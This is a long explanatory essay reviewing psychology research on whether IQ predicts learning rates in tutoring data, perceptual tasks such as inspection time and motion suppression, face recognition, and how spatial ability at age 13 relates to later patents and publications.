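Estimates of the gap between fast and slow learners range from about 15% to a factor of two. According to Skycak, students at the 75th percentile for learning rate gained 1.5 times as many percentage points per question as those at the 25th, and about twice as much in log-odds. The Hechinger Report's figures, 2.6 points for the fastest quarter of students and 1.7 for the slowest, also give a ratio of 1.5. But the reported difference in attempts, seven against eight, is only about 15%, and the typical spread in log-odds, 0.018 around an average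 of 0.09, implies a ratio of about 1.2. The figures presumably differ because they summarise the 27 datasets in different ways, and the lower ones fit the reported number of attempts better.

Even at the lower ratio, a course with 100 skills takes 700 exercises at seven attempts per skill and 800 at eight. The gap from differences in starting level is much larger, about 400 exercises against 1,300. So it matters more whether the starting level reflects mostly what students already knew or partly how quickly they picked up the lesson than whether learning rates differ by a fifth or by half.

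### Which attempts go into the estimate

The small spread in learning rates may also depend on how much practice the analysis included. For *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original result. They then refitted the same model to different parts of the data.

In one online college course, the typical student made five attempts at a skill, but the longest run of attempts was 326. Only 16% of runs had more than ten attempts, but those runs produced 80% of the observations and so dominated the estimates.

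Long runs can hide differences in learning speed, because people improve quickly at first and then level off, while the model fits a single straight line. Suppose one student gains 1.0 log-odds over the first ten attempts, another gains 0.5, and neither improves after that. Their average rates per attempt are 0.10 and 0.05 over ten attempts, and 0.010 and 0.005 over 100. The first student still learned twice as fast, but the difference between the rates is only a tenth as large.

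Lee and colleagues began by keeping only the first ten attempts of every run, which was possible in 20 datasets. Across these datasets, the estimated spread of learning rates between students grew by a median of 118%, and it rose in 18 of them. The median change in the spread of starting levels was only −1.5%.

They also split the data into runs of up to ten attempts and longer runs, and fitted the model to each group separately. Only nine datasets had enough of both. In all nine, the spread of learning rates was larger among the short runs, typically more than three times as large. The spread of starting levels was again about the same in both groups.

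In a high-school geometry dataset, for instance, the short runs had an average rate of 0.204 and a standard deviation between students of 0.103. A student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.31 log-odds per attempt, three times the 0.10 gained by a student one standard deviation below. Starting at 65%, they would need about three and eight attempts, respectively, to reach 80%. In the long runs of the same dataset, the corresponding rates were 0.09 and 0.07. The exact numbers are not very reliable because the dataset has only 51 students, but the direction is the same in the other eight datasets.

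Part of the reason may be which students produce the short runs. Many tutoring systems move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners stop early and long runs come disproportionately from students who are struggling. Other runs are short because the student gave up. Short runs also carry less information about each student, which may itself distort the estimates. Lee and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, and they say their refits don't prove that students learn at very different rates. The refits do undermine the claim that the records show learning rates to be nearly equal.

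The same problem complicates an exception in the original data. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that learning rates varied more in the six language datasets, and attributed this to differences in memory. That would fit the laboratory findings on word pairs. The spread was especially large for Chinese vocabulary, at 0.100 compared with a typical 0.018. But no student in that dataset attempted any word more than four times, so the short runs could account for some of the excess.

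### School studies that measured ability

Studies of pupils who took both ability tests and repeated school tests are closer to the original puzzle, though they can't show how many practice attempts pupils made. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* (Brandt and Lechner, 2022) followed two German samples, 3,778 pupils from fourth to seventh grade and 4,942 from seventh to ninth. The pupils had taken a short matrices test two years before their first reading and mathematics tests.

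Pupils with higher matrices scores did better on the first tests and also gained more by the second, even after Brandt and Lechner allowed for sex, parents' occupation and type of school. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be diligent and organised, predicted gains only in mathematics and only in the older group. They found no convincing evidence for their prediction that bright pupils would benefit more from being diligent.

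Another German study, *Is There Evidence for Intelligence-by-Conscientiousness Interaction in the Prediction of Change* (Hufer-Thamm, Starr and Steinmayr, 2023), followed 1,043 pupils from age 11 to 15, using school marks instead of tests. The marks in mathematics and German came from photographs of report cards. Diligence made up slightly for lower fluid intelligence in pupils' initial mathematics marks, but not in how those marks changed over time. The researchers found no such effect for marks in German.

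Marks are less suited than tests to tracking how much a pupil learns. Brandt and Lechner's tests used a common scale, so a pupil's ninth-grade score could be compared with their seventh-grade score. A mark mostly reflects how well a pupil meets that year's demands, which rise every year, so a pupil who learns a great deal but stays second in the class will keep the same mark.

Prior knowledge sometimes predicts performance at school better than IQ does. The literature review in *The Moderating Role of Intelligence and Prior Knowledge* cites a correlation of 0.60 between IQ in seventh grade and mathematics performance in eighth. But in another study, which followed children from kindergarten for three years, early skill at counting and comparing quantities predicted mathematics performance at the start of school, while scores on a Wechsler scale did not. The review concludes that intelligence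 is a good predictor of initial performance at school and that prior knowledge is a better predictor of later gains. The kindergarten study fits poorly with the claim about initial performance, and Brandt and Lechner's results on gains fit poorly with the claim about later gains.

Maria Theobald, Wolfgang Schneider and Franzis Preckel studied metacognitive knowledge in mathematics, meaning knowledge of which strategy suits a given task and why. Such knowledge may itself help people learn. As Litvak (2026) reports in *Higher intelligence might accelerate the development of metacognitive knowledge in mathematics*, they tested 1,050 fifth-graders at seven academically selective schools in southern Germany. The pupils took an intelligence test once, at the start, and a test of metacognitive knowledge at three points over two school years.

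Pupils with higher intelligence scores gained more of this knowledge over the two years. Motivation, initial knowledge of mathematics and being in a class for gifted pupils were unrelated to the gains. Because the schools had selected their pupils, a restricted range of scores may have weakened the link. The study's design cannot show that intelligence caused the larger gains.

This result suggests how both sides of the puzzle could be right. Tutoring software points out errors at once, offers hints and chooses the next exercise, so pupils depend less on having good strategies of their own. Koedinger thinks students probably do learn at different rates with pencil and paper, where some are better than others at checking their work and seeking help. IQ could then matter a great deal in ordinary lessons and homework, and much less to how much pupils learn from each exercise in a good tutoring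 program, though nobody has tested this directly.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive study would measure IQ with a full battery, test students before any instruction, and teach material that is new to all of them. A second test after the lesson but before practice would separate what students already knew from what they learned from the lesson. Everyone would then do the same number of exercises on each skill, whether or not they had mastered it, so that each learning rate was estimated from the same amount of practice. The researchers would need to fit a curve that can level off and check that students who learn quickly on one set of skills also do so on another. Giving half the students the software and the other half a textbook with an answer key would test whether hints and feedback narrow the differences between students.

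If IQ predicted gains from the lesson but not from the exercises, the exam results and the regular learning rates would both hold, but "starting level" would be a misleading name because it would partly reflect fast learning. If IQ also predicted the gain per exercise, the regularity would largely result from fitting straight lines to uneven records. If IQ predicted neither gain after accounting for the first test, the high scorers' advantage in the exams would come mainly from what they already knew at 11 or from extra practice afterwards.

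## Seeing motion, brief lines, faces and objects

People with higher IQs tend to do better on perceptual tasks, but for most of these tasks the link is modest, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. Learning more at school can hardly explain why they are better at judging which of two lines is longer, because that takes no lessons and hardly any vocabulary. A 2013 experiment on moving stripes seemed to show a much stronger link, but two larger studies failed to find one that strong. Recognising faces seems to have little to do with IQ.

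### Spearman's claim about the senses

In his 1904 paper, Spearman tested how finely schoolchildren could distinguish musical pitches, the brightness of lights, and weights. Binet and Simon's test did not exist yet, so he estimated the children's intelligence from their school performance and other people's judgements of how clever they were. In a village school, the sensory tests correlated on average 0.38 with these estimates. His new correction for measurement error raised the figure to about 1. He concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was the same as what the estimates of intelligence had in common.

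The correction raised the correlation from 0.38 to 1 because he treated the correlation among the three sensory tests, only about 0.25, as their reliability. A child's good ear for pitch therefore counted as error unless the child was also good at judging lights and weights. The corrected value describes a general sensory ability that no single test measures, and it is based on a few dozen children.

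### Inspection time

Later researchers looked for a purer test of perception. The one they have studied most measures inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to tell two clearly different things apart. The usual figure looks like the Greek letter pi with one leg longer than the other. In *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?*, Eisma and de Winter (2020) made the long leg twice the length of the short one, so anybody with a second to look would see which was longer.

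Each trial began with a marker in the middle of the screen, followed by a blank screen. The figure then appeared for 14 to 153 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) before a pattern called a mask covered it, so that people could not keep studying it. They pressed a key to say which leg was longer. They could take their time answering, because the task limits only how long people see the figure. Some researchers score the exposure time at which a person gets, say, 90% right, while others, including Eisma and de Winter, count correct answers.

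In 2001 Grudnik and Kranzler pooled 92 studies with more than 4,100 people. Inspection time correlated −0.30 with IQ, meaning that people with higher IQs tended to need less time. Correcting for measurement error and range restriction strengthened the correlation to −0.51. The corrected correlation was −0.44 among children, not significantly different from the −0.51 among adults.

People get better at the inspection time test when they take it again, and half or more report using a visual illusion as a cue, such as a flash on the side of the shorter leg or the impression that this leg grows as the mask covers it. Inspection time may therefore not be the nearly pure index of mental speed, and hence possible cause of intelligence, that some researchers took it to be.

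Eisma and de Winter tested 147 engineering students without any practice, and 27 scored below 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Students who noticed a flash did better than those who did not, and students who blinked while the figure was on the screen did worse. The researchers then gave 159 new students fuller instructions and practice trials. Accuracy rose substantially, and students who saw illusions such as the flash no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers suspect the illusions are a by-product of understanding the task.

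If an inspection time score partly reflects how quickly someone learns an odd procedure, a high IQ may produce a good inspection time rather than the reverse. In the second group, accuracy correlated only 0.18 with a short version of Raven's matrices. That figure is probably an underestimate, because the test was short and the participants were all master's students in engineering.

### Large and small moving stripes

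People with higher IQs do somewhat better on most perceptual tasks. In *A Strong Interactive Link between Sensory Discriminations and Intelligence*, Melnick, Harrison and colleagues (2013) predicted a task on which they would do better in one condition and relatively worse in another. The eyes take in far more than the brain can process, so an efficient brain should suppress what is unlikely to matter, such as large moving patterns, which usually belong to the background. Some neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the brain respond less when a moving pattern also fills the region around the spot they are tuned to. People therefore need to look longer at a large, clearly visible pattern than at a small one to tell which way it is moving. Vision researchers call this spatial suppression.

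The participants saw a patch of drifting stripes and said whether it was moving left or right. Nobody asked them to ignore anything. A program adjusted the exposure according to their answers, until it found the shortest one at which they were reliably correct. From these thresholds the researchers computed a suppression index:

suppression index = log₁₀(threshold for the large patch) − log₁₀(threshold for the small patch)

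In the larger of the two experiments, the average threshold was about 39 ms for a patch 1.8 degrees across (roughly two finger-widths at arm's length) and about 80 ms for one 7.2 degrees across. Someone with these thresholds has an index of 0.31. An index of zero means size makes no difference to the threshold.

In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the index correlated 0.64 with IQ. Duje Tadin, one of the researchers, told the University of Rochester that the result was so strong he took it for a fluke. The team repeated the experiment with 53 people, changed some of the methods, gave the full Wechsler test, and found a correlation of 0.71. That is almost as high as the correlations between the main parts of the Wechsler test and its total score, which range from 0.72 to 0.86. Although the task is visual, the index correlated more strongly with verbal comprehension (0.69) than with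 perceptual reasoning (0.47).

In the second experiment, people with higher IQs had shorter thresholds for small patches (r = −0.46), but thresholds for large patches were not significantly related to IQ. A higher IQ went with a longer threshold for large patches only after the researchers controlled for each person's speed with small ones. High scorers were worse with large patches than expected from their speed with small ones, but this doesn't mean they were bad at seeing large patterns.

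To check that suppression was responsible, the researchers showed the 12 people in the first experiment very faint stripes. With such stripes, suppression hardly operates and larger patches are easier to judge. The index then correlated only 0.07 with IQ. This fits their explanation, but with 12 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

Melnick and colleagues also drew 9,999 random groups of 15 from their 53 participants. The correlation was significant in 93% of the groups, so they concluded that a fairly small sample is enough to reveal the link. The exercise can't support that conclusion because it only shows what happens in small samples from a population that resembles those 53 people, and it was not known whether they were typical.

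### What larger samples found

Other laboratories tried the task, and the correlation shrank as the samples grew. The table also includes *GABA predicts visual intelligence* (Cook, Hammett and Larsson, 2016), which measured another kind of suppression, where a patterned surround makes the stripes inside it look fainter. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with each result.

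| Study | People | Correlation of suppression with IQ or g | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | 9 | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Melnick and colleagues, first experiment | 12 | 0.64 | 0.10 to 0.89 |
| Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza | 47 | 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.64 |
| Melnick and colleagues, second experiment | 53 | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| Troche and colleagues | 177 | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.14 |
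| Makowski and colleagues | 273 | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.05 |

Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza (2018), in *Testing the link between visual suppression and intelligence*, are the only independent team in the table to find a positive link with the moving stripes. They attribute their lower correlation to a shortage of very high IQs in their sample. When they removed everyone with an IQ above 120 from the 2013 data, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.41. But IQs in their own sample varied nearly as much as in the original (a standard deviation of 11.5 against 12.8). By the usual formula for range restriction, that difference would lower 0.71 only to about 0.67. They also measured surround suppression with a task that involved detecting faint stripes, and it did not correlate with IQ (−0.10) or with motion suppression (0.10).

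Troche, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *On the relationship between spatial suppression, speed of information processing*, found no link in 177 young adults. A sample of that size would almost certainly have detected a true correlation of 0.45. But they used an ordinary gaming monitor, on which suppression is weaker, and more than doubled the contrast to compensate. Their participants needed about 82 ms for the small patch, twice as long as in the other studies, so the equipment could explain the null result.

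*On the interplay of temporal resolution power and spatial suppression* (Makowski, Rammsayer and colleagues, 2022) addressed that objection by using the same kind of projector, software and contrast as the second 2013 experiment. The 273 participants had thresholds much like the original ones, and 99% of them showed suppression. Those with higher intelligence showed slightly less suppression. Tadin co-authored both larger studies.

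In both samples, people with higher intelligence did need slightly shorter exposures to see which way a patch was moving, whatever its size and whether or not the motion looked like background. The correlations were −0.16 to −0.19 among the 177 adults and −0.17 to −0.26 among the 273.

### How small samples produce large correlations

A correlation from a dozen people can be far above or below the true value. Researchers seldom publish the low ones, because journals and authors prefer statistically significant results, and in a small sample only a large correlation is significant. With 12 people, r has to reach about 0.58. If the true correlation is 0.2, about 9% of such studies would reach that threshold by chance, and all of them would find a correlation of at least 0.58, nearly three times the true value. With 273 people, r only has to reach 0.12, so a true correlation of 0.2 can be significant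 without being overestimated.

The suppression index has a further problem because it is a difference between two scores, like Woodrow's practice gains. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza found that IQ correlated −0.21 with the threshold for small patches and 0.26 with the threshold for large ones, neither significant. Because these correlations had opposite signs, subtracting one threshold from the other combined them into a significant correlation of 0.43. Makowski and colleagues point out that the signs could have differed by chance. They apply the same doubt to their own correlation of −0.17, which a slightly stronger link for large patches was enough to produce.

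Troche and colleagues consider the small samples the most plausible reason for the original result. That is convincing for the sample of 12 but much less so for the sample of 53, where a correlation of 0.71 would arise about once in a billion tries if the true value were zero. Something systematic probably set those 53 volunteers apart. They were older, 33 on average against 21 or 22 in the two larger studies, and suppression weakens with age, but the correlation was still 0.62 among the 24 who were 25 or younger. Nobody has explained the difference. For adults under 30, at least, the two large samples make a strong positive link very unlikely.

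### Reaction times and wandering attention

Results for reaction time are similar to those for inspection time. Troche and colleagues also gave their participants a common reaction time task, in which a plus sign appears in one of several rectangles and the person presses the matching key. Average times rose from 240 ms with one rectangle to 438 ms with six, and reaction times had correlations with g between −0.20 and −0.28.

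A person's slow responses tend to predict IQ better than their fast ones. If each participant responds 100 times, a researcher can sort each person's responses from fastest to slowest, divide them into groups of 20, and correlate each group's average time with IQ across all participants. The correlation usually strengthens towards the slow end, a pattern psychologists call the worst performance rule. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* (Schubert, 2019) pooled 19 studies with 3,767 people and found correlations with cognitive ability of −0.18 for the fastest responses, −0.28 for average ones and −0.33 for the slowest.

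Two thirds of that increase comes between the fastest responses and the average ones, and the fastest responses are only weakly related to ability. Schubert therefore proposed the name "not-best performance rule", according to Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues (2020) in *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*

A popular explanation is that attention slips more often in people with lower scores. Welhaf and colleagues examined this with data from about 500 undergraduates. Experimenters had interrupted the students at unpredictable moments to ask what they were thinking about. The slowest responses were especially slow in students whose minds wandered more, as the explanation predicts. However, working memory was linked about equally to average and slowest responses. The study had no IQ test, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

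Attention may also account for what Spearman noticed. Melnick and colleagues cite modern studies that, like him, compared what several sensory tests have in common with what several intelligence tests have in common. The correlation between the two factors was 0.68 to 0.92, below his estimate of 1 but far above the correlation for any single task. *Attention control* (Tsukahara, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) also measured people's ability to control their attention, in two large studies, and found no direct link between sensory discrimination and intelligence after allowing for that ability. The models used can't prove which ability depends on which. Still, making hundreds of nearly identical judgements about tones or lines requires focus, and this may be what the sensory tests share with an IQ test.

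### Recognising faces

Recognising faces also requires fine visual discrimination, but it seems to have little to do with IQ. The standard measure is the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people study six unfamiliar faces and then pick them out from among similar ones, in new lighting and from new angles. Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014), in *Face recognition*, averaged the correlations between this test and IQ from earlier studies and found a mean of 0.01 after correcting for range restriction.

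A noisy test could also produce a correlation near zero, as with the implicit learning tasks, but the face test is as reliable for its length as the Wechsler scale. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* summarises a twin study in which face test scores correlated 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins, which suggests that genes account for much of the difference between people. Shakeshaft and Plomin reported in 2015, from tests of about 2,000 British twins, that most of this genetic influence was not shared with general cognitive ability.

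Face recognition is separate even from other kinds of recognition. Wilmer and colleagues found that scores on the face test shared only 3% of their variance with memory for word pairs in a sample of about 3,000 people (a correlation of about 0.17), and 7% with memory for abstract paintings in a sample of nearly 4,500 (about 0.26).

Some researchers doubt that the link with IQ is zero. The 2025 study *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* estimated g from tests of several abilities and found that it predicted face processing. The paper suggests that studies that found no link tended to use poorer intelligence tests or samples with a narrow range of ability. The problem of narrow range applies less to the average of 0.01, which is already corrected for it. Some of the disagreement may also come from what researchers count as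 face processing, since the term can cover spotting a face or reading its expression as well as remembering whose it is. A weak positive link seems more likely than none.

### Recognising objects

People with developmental prosopagnosia, or lifelong face blindness, can still recognize objects normally. In *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia*, researchers gave 30 people with the condition a test built like the face test but with unfamiliar invented objects. As a group they did about as well as other people, and 22 of the 30 had severely impaired face recognition but normal object recognition.

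Isabel Gauthier, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, and her colleagues have found a broader ability that covers many kinds of objects, which they call *o*. In *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness*, Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier (2026) describe it as the ability to distinguish things that look alike, such as two species of bird. Researchers usually measure it with invented objects, so that birdwatchers have no advantage. Once random error is removed, people seem to rank the same on *o* whether the tests show birds and planes or shapes they have never seen before.

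The introduction to *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability* summarizes earlier studies as showing that object recognition ability (*o*) predicts performance on visual tasks beyond what general intelligence predicts. The two may still be related, and someone good at matrix puzzles may well be somewhat better than average at telling birds apart. Experience also contributes, since among people with musical training, scores on different musical notation tasks still correlate after researchers control for *o* and other general abilities.

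Matrix items and face tests both use pictures, but people solve them in different ways. They can solve a matrix in steps that are easy to put into words, such as adding a stripe. Mental rotation, in which one imagines a shape turned to another angle, also leaves something to work out. A face just looks familiar or unfamiliar, with nothing to work out, and few people can say which detail made it look that way.

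Learning word pairs is also a memory task, yet it correlated about 0.4 with IQ, so memory alone does not explain why IQ hardly helps with faces. People can learn word pairs with deliberate tricks, such as inventing a story that joins the two words, and faces leave much less room for this. That would explain the difference, but it is a guess that none of these studies tested.

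## Spatial ability at thirteen and inventions decades later

Imagining a shape turned to another angle takes some reasoning, unlike recognising a face, and people who are good at it tend to have high IQs. Spatial tests also provide some information that other tests miss. In the United States, researchers gave one to 13-year-olds who already had excellent scores in mathematics and verbal reasoning. About 35 years later, the spatial scores helped to distinguish those who held patents from those who published in the humanities. The mathematical, verbal and spatial scores together accounted for less than a fifth of the differences between the groups.

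### Rotating a shape and folding a sheet

Shakeshaft, Rimfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Rotation is visualisation, 3D is 2D*, define spatial ability as the capacity to picture objects and the relations between them, and to change that picture in one's head. The relations may be between separate objects, such as the landmarks of a city, or between the parts of one object, such as a DNA molecule (both examples are from Uttal, 2013).

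The classic test of spatial ability is mental rotation, which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler introduced in 1971. As the Psychonomic Society's *Tying it all together* explains, people see two shapes at different angles and must quickly decide whether they are the same object or mirror images. In a two-dimensional example, a capital L given a quarter turn clockwise has its long stroke lying flat and its short stroke pointing down from the left end. If the short stroke pointed up from the left end, the figure would be a mirror image and could not be turned on the page to make an L.

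A paper-folding item shows a square sheet being folded in stages and then punched. Suppose someone folds the left half over the right, then the top half over the bottom, and punches one hole near the bottom right corner of the folded sheet. The punch goes through four layers, so the open sheet has four holes, one near each corner. A tempting wrong answer shows four holes clustered around the centre, which would be right if the punch had gone in near the top left corner of the folded sheet, where the two folds meet.

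Some spatial test batteries also include mechanical reasoning. Newcombe (2010) reprints an item in which test takers see one wheel turning and must say which way another wheel will go. Picturing the motion helps, but so does knowing how machines work. Munoz-Rubke and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, conclude that mechanical reasoning is not purely spatial.

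### What is left after the general factor

Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues tested 2,660 British twins aged 19 to 22 for *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence* (2020). The twins found their way around a virtual town using a map, landmarks and directions, and about three quarters of them also took ten more traditional tests, including mental rotation and paper folding. All 16 tests correlated positively with one another, from 0.17 to 0.56. Each test correlated moderately with g, and what the 16 had in common correlated with g more strongly.

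Researchers can use twins to estimate how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. The estimate was 84% for the common spatial factor but only 14% to 57% for the single navigation tests, partly because single tests contain more random error.

The researchers then estimated that 55% of the genetic variance in spatial ability was shared with g, which implies a correlation of about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) between the genetic influences on the two. The other 45% was independent of g. Multiplying that 45% by the heritability of spatial ability, 0.84, gives 0.38, so about 38% of the variance in spatial ability was both genetic and unrelated to g.

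That probably overstates what an IQ score misses, because none of the tests of g that the twins took between the ages of 7 and 16 was spatial, whereas a full IQ battery usually includes some spatial tasks, such as rebuilding designs with blocks. The passage of time is a smaller worry, because the results hardly changed when the researchers used only the tests from age 16. Spatial tests overlap heavily with g but also measure something else.

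### A college entrance exam for 13-year-olds

Studies that last decades can test whether that something else matters outside the laboratory. The best known is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The brightest 13-year-olds get nearly everything right on tests for their own age, so those tests cannot distinguish between them. Stanley therefore gave them the SAT, the American college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds.

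According to Lubinski and Benbow's *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), a child who scored at least 500 in mathematics or 430 in the verbal part by age 13 was in the top 1 in 200 at the time. The cut-offs for the top 1 in 10,000 were 700 and 630. Among able students, the sum of the two scores is also a good measure of general intelligence.

In the late 1970s, 563 of these children, 393 boys and 170 girls, took spatial tests meant for final-year high school students. Half of the spatial score came from mechanical reasoning and half from Space Relations, a test of working out what solid a flat pattern will make when folded. Thompson (2013), a psychologist who blogged about the study, quotes its description of the sample and tests.

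In *Creativity and Technical Innovation* (2013), Kell, Lubinski and colleagues counted the patents and refereed publications the 563 had produced by about age 48. They chose these because independent experts have to approve both. They are workable but crude measures of original work. A minor improvement to a hinge counts as a patent just as the first transistor does, and a gifted novelist or surgeon may have no patent or refereed paper.

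Of the 563 participants, 160 had at least one such achievement. The researchers put each of them into a single group:

| Achievement by about age 48 | People |
|---|---|
| Publication in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 65 |
| Publication in biology or medicine | 35 |
| Publication in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences | 27 |
| Patent but no publication | 33 |
| None of these | 403 |

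Kell and colleagues then used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighting of test scores that best separates the groups' averages. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance between the kinds of achievement. The spatial score accounted for another 7.6%, a gain that psychologists call incremental validity.

People who later held patents had been stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning at 13, while those who later published in the humanities and social sciences had been stronger in verbal reasoning. Those who published in science and engineering tended to be strong in everything. Lubinski and Kell (2018), in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts*, add that the patent holders matched the science and engineering group in spatial ability but not in mathematics or verbal reasoning.

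Lubinski and Benbow take this as support for the psychologist Howard Gardner's remark that spatial skill determines how far a person will go in science. The analysis doesn't support that much, because it compares people who had all achieved something and shows which direction they took, not how far they went. It also doesn't show how well the scores separated the 160 from the other 403.

The way Stanley selected the children probably made the spatial score look like a better predictor than it would in an ordinary class. He had picked them for high mathematical or verbal scores, which narrowed the range of those scores and weakened them as predictors more than the spatial score. The groups were also small, and a formula fitted to 160 people always reflects some chance variation. But predicting outcomes 35 years later is hard, and both steps were statistically significant.

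### An ordinary sample of 400,000

Before the patent study, the same team had published results on the 563 children's college majors and jobs. David Lohman, who refereed that paper, wondered whether the pattern would hold among less select students. To find out, the researchers used data from Project TALENT, which tested about 400,000 American high school students for a week each in 1960 and contacted them again one, five and eleven years after they left school.

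Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009) found the same pattern in this broad sample in *Spatial Ability for STEM Domains* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Students who went on to degrees in engineering, physical science, mathematics or computing had, on average, higher spatial than verbal scores. Verbal scores were higher in every other field except bachelor's degrees in business. The future engineers and physicists also had higher general ability than most other graduates, so spatial ability added to the effect of g rather than replacing it.

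One of the researchers wrote in KQED's *Why we need to value spatial creativity* that roughly 70% of the students in the top 1% for spatial ability were not in the top 1% for either mathematics or verbal reasoning. A talent search that uses only the SAT will miss most of these spatially gifted students. Still, roughly 15% of the men whom the SAT would have missed earned bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with a usual rate of about 5%.

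Project TALENT followed its students only to about age 29, which is early for inventions. Its outcomes are degrees and occupations, so it confirms that students with higher spatial ability are more likely to enter technical fields, but not that they are more likely to invent things once there.

### Whether more ability still helps in the top 1%

Some researchers think that ability stops mattering for original work above a certain IQ, often put at 120. Researchers can use SMPY to test this at much higher scores. The top 1% begins at an IQ of about 137, according to Park (2007), or 135 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, and it covers more than a third of the range of scores.

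Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into four equal groups by their SAT scores at 13. The lowest group averaged 858 points on the two parts combined and the highest 1,231. More than 25 years later, the researchers counted doctorates, scientific publications, literary publications, patents and incomes in the top 5%. For each of these outcomes, the odds in the highest group were between 2.3 and 5 times those in the lowest.

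An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of chances. If 5% of the lowest group had a patent, their odds would be 5 to 95. Tripling those odds for the highest group gives 15 to 95, or about a 14% chance, so about 86% of that group would still have no patent. Even the lowest group patented at a far higher rate than the general population, in which about 1% of people have a patent.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, compared people with the same highest degree to test whether high scorers publish more only because they get more education. Among 1,586 participants, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate.

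A referee suggested another explanation. Teachers may have learned of the SAT scores and given the best scorers special opportunities that got them into better graduate schools, and those schools may account for their later achievements. The team split the people with graduate degrees into 240 who had attended one of the 15 top-ranked schools and 766 who had gone elsewhere. In each group, the quarter with the highest mathematics scores was well ahead of the lowest quarter. The ranking of the graduate school therefore can't be the whole explanation, though encouragement at 14 could still work in other ways, such as through a mentor or a summer course.

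These results are hard to square with a threshold anywhere near IQ 120, at least for achievements of this academic and technical kind.

### The laureates whom Terman turned away

An earlier American study looks like a counterexample. In 1921, Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began choosing Californian schoolchildren with high IQs, and he followed 1,528 of them. He hoped to find future geniuses, but the group produced few eminent scientists. According to a 2016 feature in Nature, Terman rejected William Shockley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, because his IQ of 129 was too low. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* recounts that Luis Alvarez, another future laureate in physics, took Terman's test at about ten and also scored too low.

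Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, confirm that Terman screened both boys and rejected them for their scores. Accounts differ on the exact figures, and some put both boys in the mid-130s. The paper's title suggests that Terman missed them because great scientists are rare and his IQ cutoff was high. The usual lessons drawn from the story are that IQ doesn't matter for great science, or that Terman's mostly verbal test overlooked spatial talent.

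Nobel Prizes are so rare that even a very good selection method will often find no winners. Suppose that one person in 100,000 wins a science prize and that the children in Terman's study were 50 times as likely to do so. Each would have a 1 in 2,000 chance, so the expected number of laureates among the 1,528 children is 0.76. The chance of getting none is about 47%.

A high cut-off is also likely to miss future prizewinners. About 8% of children have IQs between 120 and 135, compared with 1% above 135. Even if each child in the higher band were eight times as likely to win a prize, the two bands would produce about the same number of laureates. Gwern, an independent writer, adds that children who score extremely high at an early age tend to score closer to average later, so some of those chosen were less exceptional than they seemed.

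Shockley and Alvarez may well have had unusual spatial gifts, but two cases can't show that a spatial test would have identified them. Stanley's method was also more like Terman's than it seems, since the SAT total is close to an IQ score. His method differed in using a harder test and recording abilities separately.

### Interests and parents as rival explanations

A child who loves taking engines apart may get good at spatial tests, choose engineering and end up with a patent. Interest would then explain much of the link between spatial scores and patents. The SMPY data are consistent with this, because by 18 the students who liked mathematics and science best already had spatial and mathematical strengths, while those who preferred the humanities had verbal ones. John Achter and colleagues reported in 1999 that the gifted students' preferences, measured by questionnaire, explained 13%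 of the variance in their college majors beyond what their SAT scores explained.

Spatial ability could also predict patents only because it leads people into fields like engineering, where patents are much more common than in fields like history. A fairer test of whether spatial ability helps people invent would compare engineers with other engineers, but the patent group has only 33 people, too few for much of a comparison like that.

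Opportunity is the other rival explanation. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) examined it in *The Social Origins of Inventors* by linking Finnish tax, patent and military records for about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754 became inventors. Most Finnish men take an IQ test during military service at around 20. The economists used the visuospatial part, which resembles Raven's matrices, so it measures fluid intelligence at least as much as the ability to rotate shapes.

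In Finland, sons of the highest-earning fathers were about ten times as likely to become inventors as sons of the lowest-earning fathers, even though education there is free. When the economists accounted for the parents' education and social position and the son's own IQ, the estimated effect of the father's income shrank by two thirds. The effect of a high IQ was almost five times as large as that of a high-income father. The IQ effect remained when they compared brothers close in age, who grow up in much the same home, so family circumstances are unlikely to explain the whole link.

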